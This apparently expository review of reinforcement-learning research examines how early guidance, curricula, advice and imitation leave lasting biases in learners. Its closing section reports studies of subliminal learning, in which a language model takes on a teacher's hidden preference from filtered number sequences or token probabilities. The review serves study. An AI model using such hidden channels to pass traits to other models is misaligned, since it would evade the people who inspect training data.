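| Starting gap | Probability of the better option | Time to even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | about 2 |
| 5 | 0.7% | about 79 |
| 10 | 0.005% | about 11,000 |

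At a learning rate of 0.1, recovering from a gap of 10 takes about 110,000 steps. If the better option were worth only 0.1 more than the other, recovery would take ten times as long.

Learning slows in the same way while guidance is creating the gap. A bonus of 2 makes the worse option better by 1, and an agent that starts from even odds then needs 11,000 units of time to reach a gap of 10. A bonus of 11 makes the worse option better by 10, and the agent reaches the same gap in 1,100 units. Strong guidance can therefore create a gap in a tenth of the time that the task's own reward needs to close it.

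With three actions, the probability of choosing the best one can fall before it rises. Mei and colleagues gave three actions rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and followed the exact gradient from two similar starting policies. Both gave the worst action a probability of 94%. One gave the best action 5% and the second-best 1%, and it was close to optimal after 100 steps. The other had those two probabilities swapped, and it took more than 7,000 steps to escape from the second-best action.

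The update rule explains the difference. At the second start, the average reward is about 0.15, so both good actions are far better than average. But the second-best action is five times as probable as the best, so its logit grows over four times as fast. Once the second-best action dominates, the average reward is close to 0.9. The best action is then only 0.1 better than average and has a tiny probability, so its logit grows very slowly. Guidance that shifts a few percentage points of probability towards a decent action can therefore long delay learning the best one, even though the agent improves quickly.

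Mei and colleagues also proved that the policy eventually becomes optimal. In this single-state setting, its expected reward after *t* steps falls short of the best by at most 1/(c²t), where *c* is the lowest probability the best action has had during training. In the slow run, *c* was at most 0.01, so this bound doesn't guarantee a shortfall below 0.1 until at least 100,000 steps. Learning can be even slower when there are many states. According to *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023), following the exact gradient in some tasks takes exponential time or longer to get within a fixed distance of the best policy.

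### Chance can make a poor choice permanent

In practice, an agent estimates the gradient from the actions it happens to take. This can prevent a recovery that would only be slow if the agent knew the exact gradient.

Natural policy gradient is a faster method that corrects for how rarely an agent takes an action. With exact gradients, it closes a gap of 10 in 10 units of time, while the plain method needs 11,000. With sampled gradients, it divides each reward's effect by the probability of the action taken. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) showed that this sampled version can get stuck permanently.

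The danger depends on the baseline, a number that the method subtracts from every reward. An action becomes more probable if the result is positive and less probable if it is negative. Chung and colleagues used two options worth 1 and 0 with a baseline of −1, so the rewards counted as 2 and 1, and whichever option the agent took became more probable, even the worse one. They ran the agent 100 times for 200 steps at each of three learning rates. It settled on the worse option in 5% of runs at the lowest rate, 14% at the middle rate and 22% at the highest. They also proved that with any fixed negative baseline, the agent has a positive probability of choosing the worse option forever.

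Guidance can make an agent much more likely never to try the better option again. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, the baseline is −1, and an adviser has left the agent with a logit gap in favour of the worse option. Each time the agent takes that option, the gap widens by at least 0.1. The chance that it never tries the better option again is the product of its probabilities of taking the worse one at every step. This is about 0.2% with no initial gap, 5% with a gap of 1, 60% with a gap of 3 and 93% with a gap of 5. In this example, advice that is only moderately strong when it stops will usually have a permanent effect.

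Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, explain why some methods can get trapped like this. If an agent keeps taking the same action, the probability that it will take any other shrinks, at a speed they call the committal rate. If that probability shrinks like 1/*t*, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent will eventually try something else. If it shrinks like 1/*t*² or faster, the sum is finite and the agent may never do so. They also proved that a method with no outside information about which action is best can be certain to reach the best policy or can shrink its shortfall faster than 1/*t*, but not both.

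With the plain method, each further reward for an action changes its logit less as the agent becomes more certain of that action, so the agent commits slowly enough to keep trying the others. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, proved that in tasks with a single state, an agent using this method tries every action infinitely often and reaches the best one. *Small steps no more* (2025) extended the result to any constant learning rate, however large, provided that no two actions have the same average reward. Under these conditions, early guidance can't permanently bias a plain softmax learner.

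That guarantee applies only in the limit. At a gap of 10, the agent tries the better option about once in 22,000 choices, and at a learning rate of 0.1 each try narrows the gap by only about 0.2. Chung and colleagues found in experiments that the plain method could also stay stuck near the worse option when the baseline was negative.

A better baseline makes the fast method safer. A common choice is the policy's current average reward. If the agent nearly always takes the worse of two options, and that option pays 0, its average is just above 0, so a reward of 0 counts as slightly negative and makes that option less probable. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proved that natural policy gradient with this baseline reaches the best policy when rewards are not random. Chung and colleagues tested this baseline on three options worth 1, 0.7 and 0, starting from a policy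 that took the best one less than 1% of the time. All 15 runs they plotted moved toward the best option. With the baseline that made the gradient estimates least noisy, some runs settled on the second-best.

Designers can also make the agent explore. Chung and colleagues proved that natural policy gradient converges to the best policy if the agent samples every action often enough and corrects each reward for how likely it was to choose that action. Exploration can decrease over time, but it must decrease more slowly than 1/√*t*, so the 1/*t* schedule described earlier is too fast for this guarantee.

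Tasks with many states show a similar pattern, though without the proofs. Chung and colleagues put an agent in a grid of four rooms, with goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 in the two nearest rooms and 1 in the farthest. Over 50 runs with the lowest baseline, the average agent ended up reaching no goal within the time limit. The researchers supplied the exact value of every action at each update, so errors in the value estimates can't explain the failure. Agents with higher baselines did better, but they kept exploring and did not fully settle on the best policy.

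### Entropy regularization removes the trap at a cost

A common way to prevent early commitment is to reward the agent for staying unpredictable. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads probability among actions, and entropy regularization adds it, multiplied by a weight τ, to the expected reward. Mei and colleagues showed in 2020 that this gives a single-state task exactly one best policy, softmax(r/τ). With exact gradients, the agent approaches that policy exponentially fast from any starting policy, so a guided agent and an otherwise identical unguided agent end up with the same policy.

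This policy, however, isn't the best one for the original task. With two options worth 1 and 0, the agent's logit for the better option settles 1/τ above its logit for the other. At τ = 0.1, the agent chooses the better option more than 99.99% of the time, so the loss is negligible. At τ = 1, it chooses it only 73% of the time and misses 27% of the available reward.

A small τ does little to speed up the escape from strong guidance. The push towards the better option grows by a factor of 1 + τ*g*, so at τ = 0.1 and a gap of 10 it only doubles at the start. Returning to even odds takes about 5,800 units of time instead of 11,000. At τ = 1, it takes about 1,100. The convergence rate that Mei and colleagues prove also depends on the lowest probability of any action during training, so convergence can be slow even when it is exponential.

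They suggest using entropy regularization first and switching it off once the best action is the most probable. The plain method then starts from a good position, wherever training began. But the time their proof allows for the first stage grows with e^(1/τ) and depends on the difference in reward between the two best actions, which the designer usually doesn't know. They also point out that the entropy bonus rewards randomness without directing the agent to the actions it knows least about.

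A KL penalty can preserve guidance even though it gives a unique best policy. Suppose the penalty has a weight of 0.2, and guidance left the fixed reference policy with a gap of 10 in favour of the worse option. The task's reward can shift that gap by only 1/0.2 = 5, so the best policy under the penalty still favours the worse option by 5 and takes the better one only 0.7% of the time. More training will not help once the agent has reached this policy, because it is already optimal for the penalised objective.

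### A network can lose its ability to learn

An agent that uses a neural network can have good data and still fail to learn from it. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to run. They let one agent collect 100 steps of experience, updated its networks 100,000 times on only those steps, and then resumed normal training. The agent had not recovered after almost a million new steps.

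Nobody would train a real agent quite this way, but milder versions of the problem occur in practice. An agent that updated its networks nine times per step, instead of the usual once, also performed badly. Nikishin and colleagues gave the experience it had collected to an agent with fresh networks, and that agent quickly came close to the best possible performance. The failing agent had all the data it needed, so missing data doesn't explain its failure.

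They therefore proposed resetting some or all of the network's layers at regular intervals while keeping the stored experience. Resets raised one method's score from 0.380 to 0.478 on 26 Atari games, and raised two others from 501 to 656 and from 569 to 762 on simulated control tasks. These scores average the middle half of the results, with each method at its best settings. An agent usually recovered within a few thousand steps of a reset, but only if it kept its stored experience.

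Resetting the network could help when guidance is withdrawn, but the new network will learn from the guide's bonuses again if they are still in the stored experience. If the stored experience includes only the task's own rewards, a reset removes what the old network learned, and the agent can start over with much better data than a beginner would have.

The name "primacy bias" suggests that the agent keeps relying on what it learned first. Nikishin and colleagues attributed the bias to overfitting to early data. According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), later researchers have moved towards causes they can measure inside the network, such as units that stop responding, weights that grow too large, and internal features that become too similar.

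Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, studied this kind of damage over much longer training. They trained networks on thousands of tasks in sequence, each to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs. Although the tasks did not get harder, the networks' accuracy fell from up to 88% on early tasks to about the level of a simple linear model, or below it, by the 2,000th.

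In a second experiment, a network learned to recognise 100 kinds of object, five more at a time, while still training on the earlier ones. At first, the earlier training made it more accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same kinds. After 40 kinds the advantage began to disappear, and by 100 its accuracy was 5% lower.

Reinforcement learning was affected even when the task stayed the same. Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated ant to walk with PPO, a standard policy gradient method. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and by 20 million steps it was failing in every episode. Most of the network's units had become inactive, and its weights had kept growing.

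A penalty on large weights reduced the damage. Continual backpropagation, which resets a tiny fraction of the least-used units at each step, worked better. Some popular techniques, including the Adam optimiser and dropout, made the problem worse.

These experiments show a general loss of the ability to learn, not a bias towards whatever was learned first. An unguided twin trained for just as long may lose the same ability. But the loss could still make guidance permanent. If both twins stop learning at the same point and one still has a habit it learned from its guide, further training will not remove the difference. The habit would then come from guidance but persist because of the loss of plasticity.

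### Half-useful lessons can do the most harm

Early training can do lasting damage in much less time, and the damage may not show in training performance. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained image classifiers on half of a data set and then on all of it, and compared them with networks trained on the full data from the start. With one standard network and training method, both groups were equally accurate on the training images, but on new images the networks trained on the full data from the start got 56.2% right and those trained on half first got 51.7%. With the Adam optimiser, the figures were 78.0% and 74.4%. Nothing in the first half of the data was wrong, yet even a few passes through it did harm.

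Logistic regression, a simpler model that can't get stuck in a poor local solution, was hardly affected. Ash and Adams also found settings under which a network with a head start did as well as a fresh one, but it then took just as long to train and seemed to have forgotten most of what it had learned in the first stage. They shrank all the weights towards zero and added a little random noise before continuing, to get the benefit of the head start without the damage.

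In *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) gave an image classifier incorrect labels at first and gradually corrected them over 1,000 passes through the data. After another 1,500 passes with correct labels, its accuracy on the training images was almost back to normal. Its accuracy on new images was still considerably below normal and had levelled off, so more of the same training seemed unlikely to help.

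Early lessons that are partly right can do more lasting damage than useless ones. Igl and colleagues varied the share of correct data in the first stage and measured how useful the resulting internal features were for the real task. Features that supported only about 30% accuracy did little lasting harm, but features that supported about 60% led to a marked drop in performance. They attribute this to the network replacing useless features but reusing mediocre ones. If this is also true of human guidance, advice that is roughly right could have a more lasting effect than advice that is plainly wrong. The result also suggests that this damage has a different cause from the inactive units in the plasticity experiments, because a network that had simply lost flexibility should have done badly after useless lessons too.

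Igl and colleagues repaired the damage with distillation, training a fresh network to copy the damaged network's answers on the training images. The fresh network became as accurate on new images as one that had never seen a wrong label. This worked because the damaged network's answers on the training images were almost all correct. If guidance had biased those answers, the fresh network would have copied the bias.

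The same approach helped in reinforcement learning. Igl and colleagues periodically copied an agent's policy into a fresh network while the agent learned to play simple video games, and this improved its average performance on levels it had not seen. In one game, *Climber*, performance improved on new levels but not on the training levels, so an engineer could not have found the problem by looking at the training levels alone.

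### Very small early differences

In deep networks, a very small change early in training can lead to a different solution. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of an image classifier, changed one slightly, and trained both with the same data, data order and random numbers. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to make the copies diverge.

Kwok and colleagues measured this mainly by blending the two sets of weights in different proportions. If the blends perform much worse than the originals, a barrier separates the two solutions. The copies also differed in how they represented images internally. The same small changes had much less effect when made just 0.5% of the way through training, and by halfway, only very large changes still produced a barrier.

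Networks with a lot of prior training were generally more stable, but not always. Kwok and colleagues took a language model at three stages of pretraining and trained each version further on five other tasks. On two of them, the version with the most pretraining was the most easily diverted.

In these experiments, almost any early guidance seems to change the final network permanently, but a small random change does the same. A guided network and one trained the same way without guidance can also perform equally well. A difference in their weights is therefore weak evidence about the guidance.

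### When does the order of tasks matter?

Curricula usually put easier material first. The best-controlled evidence on them comes from image classification, where the order often makes no difference to the final result. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained more than 25,000 networks. In their main tests, they ranked the images by difficulty and added them to the training set on 180 different schedules, trying each schedule with the easiest images first, the hardest first, and a random order.

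None of the three orders gave a statistically significant improvement over ordinary training. The best of 180 schedules will look good by chance, so Wu and colleagues ran ordinary training 540 times, divided the runs into 180 groups of three, and used the average of the best group as a benchmark. The order did change the path of learning, since networks that saw hard images first learned them sooner, but the networks ended up equally accurate.

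Starting with easy images clearly helped when Wu and colleagues cut training from the usual 35,200 steps to 1,760 or 352. It also helped when some of the labels were wrong. *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021) similarly showed mathematically that, for simple networks that learn from a stream of new examples, a curriculum speeds up learning but makes very little difference to final performance. The benefit is greatest when the examples contain a lot of irrelevant variation.

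Wu and colleagues found no harm from starting with a small part of the data, which is surprising because Ash and Adams did. The training settings may explain the difference. In Ash and Adams's tests, networks first trained on part of the data did as well as fresh ones under settings that made them forget that first stage. The same could have happened in the curriculum experiments. If so, later training was strong enough to erase the effect of the order, but a gentler final stage might not be.

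In reinforcement learning, the order of training can also determine which data the agent collects later, so it can leave a lasting bias even if the trainer never gives a bonus or advice. Take the two-path task again, where going left is worth 1 and going right is worth 1.8. A trainer who wants an easy start might close the longer right-hand path at first, so that going right earns nothing. The agent learns that left is worth 1 and right is worth 0. When the trainer opens the path, a greedy agent keeps going left and never discovers that going right now earns more. If the path had been open from the start and the agent had tried both directions, it would have learned to go right.

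Early guidance would only delay a plain softmax learner with exact gradients. If the learner trained on the easy version until it had a logit gap of 5 in favour of left, it would need about 99 units of time on the full task to return to even odds. This delay would affect the final policy only if the trainer stopped before the learner had recovered.

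## What remains after a teacher stops advising or demonstrating?

A trainer who chooses the order of tasks affects only what the learner encounters. A teacher can intervene more directly by choosing some of the learner's actions, approving or disapproving of them, or giving the learner behaviour to copy. In some methods, only the experience produced by this teaching remains afterwards. In others, the agent keeps using the advice, so someone has to decide when it should stop.

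### When the teacher chooses some actions

A teacher can occasionally suggest an action while the student still learns from the task's own reward. Taylor, Carboni and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Agents Providing Advice in Complex Video Games*, using programs that had already learned a game and could advise a beginner only a fixed number of times. The student treats an advised action as lucky exploration. It takes the action, observes the reward and updates its estimates.

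After the budget runs out, the advice can leave a lasting bias only through the estimates the student formed, because there is no bonus or stored instruction to remove. The student keeps correcting those estimates for every action it still tries.

In *Pac-Man*, each teacher could give 1,000 pieces of advice, about half the number of moves in one well-played game. Students without a teacher needed 400 to 800 games to learn, so the advice covered a tiny part of training. Giving all the advice at the start helped students that perceived the game through 16 simple features, but made no significant difference to students that used seven features designed with more care. Both kinds learned faster when the teacher gave advice only when the student was about to make an important mistake.

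The better-designed features also let an agent reach a higher final score, about 3,800 points compared with 2,600. Students with these features still learned faster when a weaker teacher corrected their mistakes, and the advice did not limit their final performance, which surpassed the teacher's.

The results were worse in a *StarCraft* task, where a soldier with a gun faces an enemy that wins any close fight. The soldier loses 0.3 points per step, so wandering for the full 1,000 steps loses 300. Walking up to the enemy and dying loses about 15, and shooting it from behind a barrier earns about 20. Taylor and colleagues gave students 50 pieces of advice from a poor teacher, and the students learned to die quickly, which was better than wandering but made the best policy much harder to discover.

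The students had found a mediocre solution and stayed there. The advice had not changed the task, and they had not learned to follow the teacher for its own sake. But the result is weak evidence of a lasting bias. The experiment ended after 400 training episodes, most ways of giving the poor advice still beat no advice over that period, and agents in this task can also learn to die quickly without a bad teacher.

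The students' starting estimates may have contributed. Taylor and colleagues made these estimates pessimistic because an optimistic student tends to try new actions before repeating the advised ones. But pessimistic estimates also make it harder for a student to leave the first option that turns out fairly well, as in the two-path task.

The effect of advice also depended on the student's learning rule, and was larger with Sarsa than with a form of Q-learning. Sarsa learns from the next action even when the teacher chose it, so a Sarsa student's estimates can reflect how well it does with help. The student then has to correct them once it is alone.

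### When the teacher approves or disapproves

Many people find it easier to react to what an agent does than to tell it what to do. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) builds on TAMER, an earlier method by Knox and Stone in which a person watches an agent and signals approval or disapproval. The agent learns to predict how much the person would approve of each action and takes the one with the highest predicted approval. A person who approves of an action has already considered where it leads, so the agent doesn't have to wait until the task ends to find out whether the action was good.

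When the person leaves, a TAMER agent keeps its model of their approval and has no other signal to correct it. In earlier tests, TAMER agents learned quickly, but agents that learned from the task's reward often overtook them. Knox and Stone therefore tested eight ways to combine a finished approval model with ordinary reinforcement learning. They required the model's influence to fade, either over time or as the agent revisits a situation, so that the best policy would stay the same.

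Some of these methods need a schedule for reducing the weight on approval. If the agent adds predicted approval to its reward, the task changes for as long as the bonus continues. Knox and Stone multiplied the weight on approval by 0.98 after each episode, which halves it about every 34 episodes. They used the same schedule when approval affected only the choice of action. In that case, the agent's value estimates come from the task's reward alone, as in PIES, but a constant weight would still affect its choices. Suppose approval at first adds 5 to the score of an action that is really 0.2 worse than another. With this schedule, the agent takes about 160 episodes to prefer the better action, even if its value estimates are already perfect.

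If an agent adds a constant multiple of predicted approval to its value estimates, both when choosing actions and when learning, the approval's influence can fade without a schedule for reducing it. By the same reasoning as in Wiewiora's proof, a Q-learning agent with a fixed approval model and a table of estimates behaves exactly like an unguided agent whose starting estimates were higher by the added amount. Experience then corrects the estimates for every action the agent keeps trying.

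In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone later compared four of the methods on two tasks, driving an underpowered car up a hill and balancing a pole on a cart. The two that influenced only the choice of action did best. Adding approval to the reward did worst, and on the pole task it made no significant difference even at its best setting. They recommend influencing what the agent tries without changing its value updates.

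The same paper introduces a version in which the person can step in at any time. Their influence rises in situations where they have recently given feedback and slowly falls after they stop, so the designer does not have to predict when they will leave.

### When approval counts as evidence

Another way to use approval is to treat "right" and "wrong" as evidence about which action is best. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, assume that the teacher knows the best action, but that each label is correct only with probability C. Suppose one of two actions has received Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, and the other has received no labels. The labels then favour the labelled action by odds of

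(C/(1 − C))^Δ to 1.

The agent multiplies these odds by the odds from its own experience. With C = 0.8 and five more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the labels favour the action by 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1.

These odds stay at 1,024 to 1 after the teacher leaves, while the evidence from the agent's experience can keep growing until it outweighs them. The guidance therefore fades relative to that evidence without a decay schedule. But it also slows the collection of contrary evidence, because an agent with no preference from its own experience will try the other action only about once in a thousand choices. If the designer had set C to 0.99, the same five labels would give odds of about 9.5 billion to 1, and the agent would practically never try the other action.

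The method also treats mistakes as random noise, which more labels will average out. A teacher who sincerely misjudges a situation will repeat the same wrong label, and each repetition makes the agent more certain of it.

Griffith and colleagues tested policy shaping with a simulated teacher on small versions of *Pac-Man* and *Frogger*. They scored total reward over 300 episodes on a scale where 0 is the unguided learner and 1 is the maximum. When the teacher correctly labeled every action, policy shaping scored 0.77 on *Pac-Man* and 0.45 on *Frogger*, compared with 0.54 and 0.11 when the agent treated labels as reward. When the teacher labeled half the actions and 80% of the labels were correct, policy shaping scored 0.13 and 0.22, compared with 0.25 and 0.09 for a method that biased the choice of action.

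The teacher gave feedback throughout, so these scores measure how fast the agents learned, not what would have remained after the feedback stopped. The competing methods did have a schedule for reducing the teacher's influence. Each label raised that influence on the labeled action by 1, and each step without a label lowered it by 0.001, so the influence of one label took 1,000 such steps to disappear.

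### When the agent stores advice and keeps following it

Krening and Feigh (2019), in *Newtonian Action Advice*, argue that most methods are "permanently influenced by the advice". They mention two exceptions. In one, the learner can acquire values that cancel bad advice, and in the other, the penalty for ignoring advice shrinks with experience. Their claim seems too broad, since in policy shaping, for instance, enough experience can outweigh a human's label even though the label is never deleted.

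In one method, when a person says "right", the agent moves right for several steps and stores that advice for each state it passes through. It follows the stored advice whenever it returns to those states, and uses reinforcement learning only in states where it has no advice. The person can replace stored advice, but the agent's own experience can't override it.

Krening and Feigh made the bias last on purpose, because people may want an agent to do a task their way. In one of their tests, the agent had to rescue someone near a radiation leak. The shortest route took 10 steps and earned 102 points. With four pieces of advice, the agent took a safer 12-step route, as the teacher wanted, and earned 100 points every time. In a study with 24 people, participants found this agent less frustrating and more intelligent than one that used policy shaping.

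Permanent advice is riskier when nobody is watching the agent. In another test, a simulated teacher gave advice at only 20% of steps. The agent sometimes kept following old advice after reaching a square next to a wall, and then walked into the wall for many episodes. Krening and Feigh point out that a person would quickly have corrected this, though that requires the person to still be there.

Advice that is nearly always right can also trap an agent that never questions it. In *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) used the hill-climbing car and a simulated teacher that was right about 95% of the time. When the agent stored advice, the teacher had to give it only 255 times on average, compared with about 134,600 times when the agent used each piece once and forgot it. At that accuracy, about 13 of the 255 stored pieces would be wrong.

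An agent that always followed its stored advice did well for a few episodes, then got stuck as the mistakes accumulated. The car has to build up momentum, so a few pushes in the wrong direction can keep it in the valley. Bignold and colleagues avoided this by having the agent follow stored advice 80% of the time at first and lowering that share by 5% each episode. This agent stayed ahead of both the agent that always followed advice and an unguided one.

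The schedule drops good advice along with bad, so it works only if the agent has learned what it needs before the advice ends. The schedule can also drop advice too slowly. When the teacher advised only on states at the bottom of the valley, the agent ended up behaving worse than an unguided learner. Bignold and colleagues suspect that the agent kept following the advice after it had stopped being useful.

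### Copying a teacher

A student can also learn by imitation, copying the actions in a set of demonstrations or, in policy distillation, another agent's outputs, such as the probabilities that agent gives to each action. If training ends there, no reward corrects any mistakes the student has copied.

Watkins, Darrell and colleagues, in *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation*, first trained an agent to follow advice such as "go to this point". A coach then guided it through new tasks, and a second policy learned to reproduce the coached behaviour without seeing the advice. In a small maze, where the agent controlled a four-legged robot, the second policy succeeded up to 80% of the time, while ordinary reinforcement learning given the same amount of supervision on the new task never succeeded. With more than three times as much supervision, reinforcement learning became nearly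 perfect, but the second policy stayed at its plateau. Although it worked without advice, it was still limited by how well the first agent had understood the coach's advice.

Kickstarting is meant to avoid this plateau by combining imitation with the task's reward and lowering the weight on imitation over time. In *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018) trained one student on 30 tasks in a simulated 3D world, using several specialist teachers. The student matched an agent trained from scratch in almost ten times fewer steps, then exceeded that agent's final performance by 42%. Good guidance can thus leave a student ahead of an unguided agent at the end of training, although the unguided agent might have caught up with more time.

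### How a penalty for departing from the teacher changes the best policy

We can calculate how much influence a teacher keeps while the weight is fixed. Let μ(a) be the probability the teacher gives to action *a*, π(a) the student's probability and r(a) the reward. With a KL penalty of weight β, the student tries to maximise

Σ π(a) r(a) − β Σ π(a) log[π(a)/μ(a)].

To find the maximum, define a candidate policy

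π\*(a) = μ(a) e^(r(a)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(a) = β log[π\*(a)/μ(a)] + β log Z. If we put this into the objective, the terms with μ cancel and leave

β log Z − β Σ π(a) log[π(a)/π\*(a)].

The student can't change the first term. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence between π and π\*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same. So the best policy under the penalty is π\*, which multiplies the teacher's probabilities by e^(r/β) and rescales them.

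Suppose the teacher takes the better of two options only 1% of the time, and that option is worth 1 more than the other. The teacher's odds of taking it are 1 to 99, and the student multiplies those odds by e^(1/β). At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, so the student takes the better option about 99.6% of the time. At β = 0.5 it is about 7.4, and the student takes the better option only 7% of the time. The student prefers the better option only when β is below 1/ln 99, or about 0.22. If that option were worth only 0.1 more, β would have to be below about 0.022, so a weight that lets the student correct large mistakes can still preserve small ones.

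Kickstarting uses a slightly different penalty, the cross-entropy −Σ μ(a) log π(a). It penalizes the student for giving little probability to actions the teacher takes, whereas the KL penalty above penalizes it for taking actions the teacher rarely takes. The two penalties give quite different results on the same example.

| Weight | Better option, KL penalty | Better option, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
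| 0.1 | 99.6% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 51% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 10% |

With a small weight, the cross-entropy student still makes the teacher's mistake in about a tenth of its choices. With a larger weight, it departs from the teacher much more readily than a student trained with the KL penalty. The difference is greatest when the teacher never takes the better option. The KL student should then never take it either, at any weight above zero, while the cross-entropy student should still take it 90% of the time at a weight of 0.1.

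### What changes when the weight reaches zero

With no penalty left, the best policy is to take the better option every time, whatever the teacher did. But the student's current policy, value estimates and stored experience do not change when the penalty ends.

A student that settled at 7% under a KL penalty of 0.5 starts the next stage at 7%. For a plain softmax learner that follows the exact gradient, the recovery formula T(g) gives about 9 units of time to return to even odds. A student that had copied the teacher exactly would start at 1% and need about 54 units, while an unguided twin might have started at even odds. The bias therefore disappears if training continues long enough, but a student deployed immediately keeps all of it. If rewards are sampled and the learning method commits too quickly, the student may never recover.

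The teacher can also influence a later training stage if developers use the distilled student as the reference policy for a new KL penalty.

### When the teacher knows more than the student

Even a perfect expert can be a poor model to copy when it acts on information the student lacks. Weihs and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the resulting loss the "imitation gap."

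In a simple example, an agent chooses between two doors, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of -1. The rewards are assigned to the doors at random each time. A sign shows which door is better, but reading it reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. The teacher already knows which door is better, so it always walks straight there. A student that can't see what the teacher knows observes only that the teacher opens each door half the time. If it copies this, it earns 0 on average, when it could earn 0.9 by reading the sign first.

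More demonstrations would not help, because the teacher never needs the sign and so never reads it. A KL penalty towards the teacher, however small its weight, would prevent the agent from reading the sign, because the teacher gives that action zero probability.

Withdrawing the teacher makes reading the sign the best policy, but the student may still not learn it. The demonstrations never showed what to do after reading, so at first the student may choose a door at random even after reading the sign. Reading then earns −0.1 on average and looks worse than not reading. The student has to keep reading the sign long enough to learn how to use it, and a student that explores little could stop before then.

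According to Watkins and colleagues, advice avoids this problem if it points towards a goal that the student could infer from its own observations, even if the student hasn't yet learned how. Taylor and colleagues avoided it by having students learn values from their own rewards instead of just copying their teachers. The advice still helped, although some of the *Pac-Man* teachers perceived the game through different features than their students did.

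### Go and mathematics with and without human examples

AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero seem to test whether human examples hold a learner back. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and used no human games. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reported that after three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0.

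The human games may have permanently limited AlphaGo, but two other differences between the programs could also explain the score. AlphaGo Zero used one set of layers both to choose moves and to judge positions, and its network learned from the results of its own search.

AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison. It used the same learning algorithm and type of network as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games, and it lost 89 to 11 to a version of Zero that had trained for 40 days. However, Master also used hand-designed inputs that Zero lacked. The researchers separately trained a network of Zero's design only to predict human moves, with no self-play. It was stronger at first, but the self-taught player overtook it within a day. To isolate the effect of the human games, they would have needed to train two identical networks with the same self-play, after first training one of them on human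 games.

The language models DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Zero (2025) are evidence for the opposite view. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO directly after pretraining, without any example solutions. R1 first learned from several thousand worked examples. In DeepSeek's original report, R1-Zero solved 71.0% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition and R1 solved 79.8%. R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and mixed languages.

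But besides the demonstrations at the start, R1 also received a reward for keeping to one language, a second round of supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, and another stage of reinforcement learning. Its readable style could come from any of these. R1-Zero was also trained on a great many human examples, which were in its pretraining text. The comparison shows that a model can learn to reason well without a special set of demonstrations at the start, but not how much of R1's final behaviour comes from those demonstrations.

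### Traits in apparently unrelated outputs

A student can also pick up a teacher's trait from examples in which no one can see it. Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait and trained a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

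"Subliminal Learning" reports little or no transfer of traits when the teacher and student came from different base models. It also proves that, under certain conditions, if both started from the same weights, one small training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. These results suggest that transfer might require a shared starting point.

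In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) worked mainly with Pythia, a family of small language models available with different starting weights and different orders of pretraining data. They trained student models on numbers from a teacher model with a favourite animal, and control students on numbers from a model without one. They then counted how many students gave the animal a higher probability than every control did.

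| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

When both the weights and the data order differed, chance alone would rarely have put more than about 2% of students above every control, so the transfer is real. It is usually tiny, although the largest rise in that group was 61 points. The medians include only students that beat every control. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at language.

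The numbers transmitted the preference partly through how often each one appeared. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. The random numbers still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo, another family of models.

Transfer between models was more consistent when the student wrote ordinary text and learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each next token. This training minimises the same KL divergence as the penalty above, but with no task reward to pull the student away. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and in the closely matched comparisons a shared starting point gave no consistent advantage. Part of the reason is that the teacher can assign too high a probability to "bear" as the next word, even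 when the text never mentions bears. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the calculation, transfer fell sharply, though it persisted between copies of the same model.

Testing a teacher's bias may not show how much of it the teacher will pass on. Tang and colleagues used invented documents to give some teachers a preference. Teachers were about as biased when the preference appeared at the start of each document as when it appeared at the end, but they passed on much less of it.

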